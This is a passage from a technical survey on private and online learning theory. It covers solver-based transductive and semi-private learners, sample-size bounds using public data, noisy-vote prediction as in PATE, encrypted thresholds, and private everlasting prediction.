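The exponential running time disappears if the learner knows in advance which T points it must label. It can then build a table of all the ways H labels them, adding one point at a time and checking whether some function in H is consistent with each possible extension. By Sauer's lemma, the table has at most about T^v rows, so this takes on the order of T^(v+1) checks. The learner can then run the optimal algorithm on the table. The whole procedure takes polynomial time only when v is fixed.

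Wu (2026), in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, shows that for larger classes, a learner making polynomially many calls to the solver cannot match halving's bound of log₂|H| mistakes, even if it knows the points in advance. If log₂|H| grows like T raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1, the learner must make on the order of √(T·log|H|) mistakes. With T = 1,000,000 points and log₂|H| = 1,000, that is about 32,000 mistakes, ignoring constants, compared with at most 1,000 for halving. A known method that calls the solver twice per round matches the lower bound. In Wu's hard classes, the solver returns only decoy functions until the learner has seen the true labels of earlier rounds, because before then the decoys score at least as well as the relevant functions on nearly every query the learner could make.

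These results limit online learners but do not extend to all private learners. Neel and colleagues noted that an efficient conversion from private to online learning would turn their barrier into a general lower bound. But Bun's one-way sequences rule out such a conversion for PAC learners if one-way functions exist. A solver-based private learner for every privately learnable class therefore remains possible, but it would need a different design from the methods above.

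### Some examples without privacy

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer introduced semi-private learning in 2014. In this setting, the learner receives labelled private examples and unlabelled public points from the same distribution. The privacy guarantee does not cover the public points, which might come from volunteers.

For thresholds, 60 public points can serve as the candidate cut-offs. By the same calculation as for the largest-positive-example rule, there is a 95 per cent chance that one of these points, or the constant function 0, gives a hypothesis with error at most 5 per cent. The exponential mechanism then chooses among only 61 candidates, and with ε = 1, about 285 private examples are enough to keep the training error of its choice within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's. This works even on an infinite line, where learning thresholds privately is impossible without public data.

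Using public data also works for encrypted thresholds. Each public ciphertext can serve as a cut-off, as in the non-private learner's output, and the learner can score them all quickly because it only compares ciphertexts. The hardness of this class therefore depends on every example being private.

Alon, Bassily and Moran showed in 2019 that a similar method works for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner lists all the ways H can label about v/α public points, keeps one function for each labelling, and lets the exponential mechanism choose among them using the private data. Two functions that agree on all the public points rarely disagree on new ones, so the list contains a good approximation to every function in H. Its logarithm is only about v·log(1/α). Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs on the order of

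v/α² + v/(αε)

private examples, even when the labels are arbitrary. The Littlestone dimension no longer matters.

This selection step is inefficient in general, because the list grows exponentially with v. Halfspaces in 100 dimensions can label 10,000 points in general position in about 10^242 ways. When v is fixed, as it is for thresholds, the list has polynomial length, and the method is fast if the learner can enumerate the list.

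Block and colleagues avoid the list by using a solver. For classification, they put the public points in the place of a separator set. Two functions in H may agree on all of these points, but two different labellings of them must differ somewhere, so the earlier privacy proof applies to the labels that the solver's answer gives to the public points. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Add the public points to the private data, with random labels and random weights.
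2. Call the solver.
3. Keep only the labels that its answer gives to the public points.
4. Call the solver again to find any function in H with those labels, and publish it.

The second call is necessary because the first answer's behaviour away from the public points could depend on a private record.

For arbitrary labels, the learner needs on the order of v²/(εα⁵) private examples under pure privacy and v²·√log(1/δ)/(εα⁴) under approximate privacy, up to further logarithmic factors. The powers of α come mostly from the number of public points. With m public points, the noise requires about m²/(εα) private examples, and m of order v/α² gives the pure-privacy bound. If some function in H fits all the data, the exponents of 1/α fall from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2.5.

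With v = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the two bounds for arbitrary labels are about 1 billion and 100 million examples respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slow selection from a list needs about 10,000. For real-valued prediction, Block and colleagues give a method that averages the solver's answers to many perturbed problems and adds more noise. Its sample size grows like v/(ε³α^14), though the dependence on α improves to α^−5 if the class is convex. They leave open whether any solver-based method can match the α^−2 dependence of the slow learners.

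The public and private points need not come from the same distribution. The learner remains accurate, but needs more examples, if every event's probability under the private distribution is at most a constant times its probability under the public one. The privacy guarantee does not depend on this assumption.

### Predictions by vote

A hospital that doesn't need to publish a classifier could keep its trained models to itself and answer questions about individual patients. Only the answers would then have to be private. A practical method called PATE started a line of work on this goal, and in 2018 Dwork and Feldman analysed similar algorithms, as did Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta.

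The basic algorithm splits the data into K separate groups and trains a non-private learner on each. Given a query x, it counts the learners that predict 1, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and answers 1 if the result exceeds K/2. Each record affects only one learner's vote, so the answer is ε-differentially private.

Suppose each learner has expected error α₀ on a random query. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a quarter or more of the learners are wrong is at most 4α₀. Otherwise the correct label leads by a margin that only noise larger than K/4 can overturn, so

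Pr[wrong answer] ≤ 4α₀ + ½·e^(−εK/4).

For thresholds, the largest-positive-example rule with 49 examples has expected error at most 1/50. With ε = 1, 13 such learners, each trained on its own 49 examples, keep the total error below 10 per cent, so 637 examples are enough for one query. In general, one query needs on the order of v/(αε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The predictor is fast if the non-private learner is fast, and it doesn't need a solver or any structure in H.

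More queries use up more of the privacy budget. Under basic composition, the number of groups grows in proportion to the number of queries, and 1,000 queries would take about 630,000 examples. Gaussian noise with the finer accounting reduces this to about 68,000 examples for δ = 10^−6. The sample size then grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a million queries would take about 2.2 million examples.

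Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta use the privacy budget still more efficiently by reserving most of it for close votes. When nearly all the learners agree, changing one record cannot alter the majority, so after a private test of the margin the algorithm can release the majority vote using almost none of the budget. In the example above, at most about 8 per cent of the queries should have close votes.

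### Why voting works on encrypted thresholds

The same predictor handles encrypted thresholds in polynomial time, with the same sample sizes, because each group only has to compare ciphertexts. This does not contradict the hardness result. The proof of that result relies on privacy covering every property of a published hypothesis, including whether it treats the numbers on either side of a training example differently.

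A voting predictor does treat them differently. The vote for label 1 falls by one each time the hidden number in the query rises past a group's largest positive example, which is one person's record. But users see only noisy answers, and the privacy guarantee covers only those answers. Finding where the vote falls would take many answers on both sides of that point, which the limit on the number of queries prevents. Publishing the K learners as a program would remove this protection.

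With public unlabelled points, a predictor can still produce a classifier. Neel and colleagues recall that one can label the public points by private vote, train an ordinary learner on them, and publish the result, which is private by post-processing. However, a few wrong votes may leave labels that no function in H fits. For parities, the final learner would then have to learn from wrong labels, and no efficient algorithm is known for that problem. This can be avoided if the voters are accurate enough to get every label right, but each group then needs far more examples.

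### Unlimited queries

The sample size of a voting predictor still depends on how many queries it must answer. Naor, Nissim, Stemmer and Yan removed most of this dependence in 2023 with private everlasting prediction, in which a predictor answers an endless stream of queries from the same distribution as the training data.

They observe that such a predictor cannot rely on one fixed hypothesis. Enough answers would reveal that hypothesis to any desired accuracy, so the predictor would amount to a private learner, and no private learner exists for thresholds on an infinite line. The predictor therefore has to keep changing its hypothesis, which requires new data. The queries are the only new data it receives, so it labels earlier queries with its current models and trains later models on them. Since the queries may also be sensitive, the definition requires privacy for them as well as for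 the training set.

For every class of finite VC dimension, including thresholds on an infinite line, an initial sample of order v² is enough, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy and privacy. The theorem bounds the number of examples but does not guarantee a polynomial running time.
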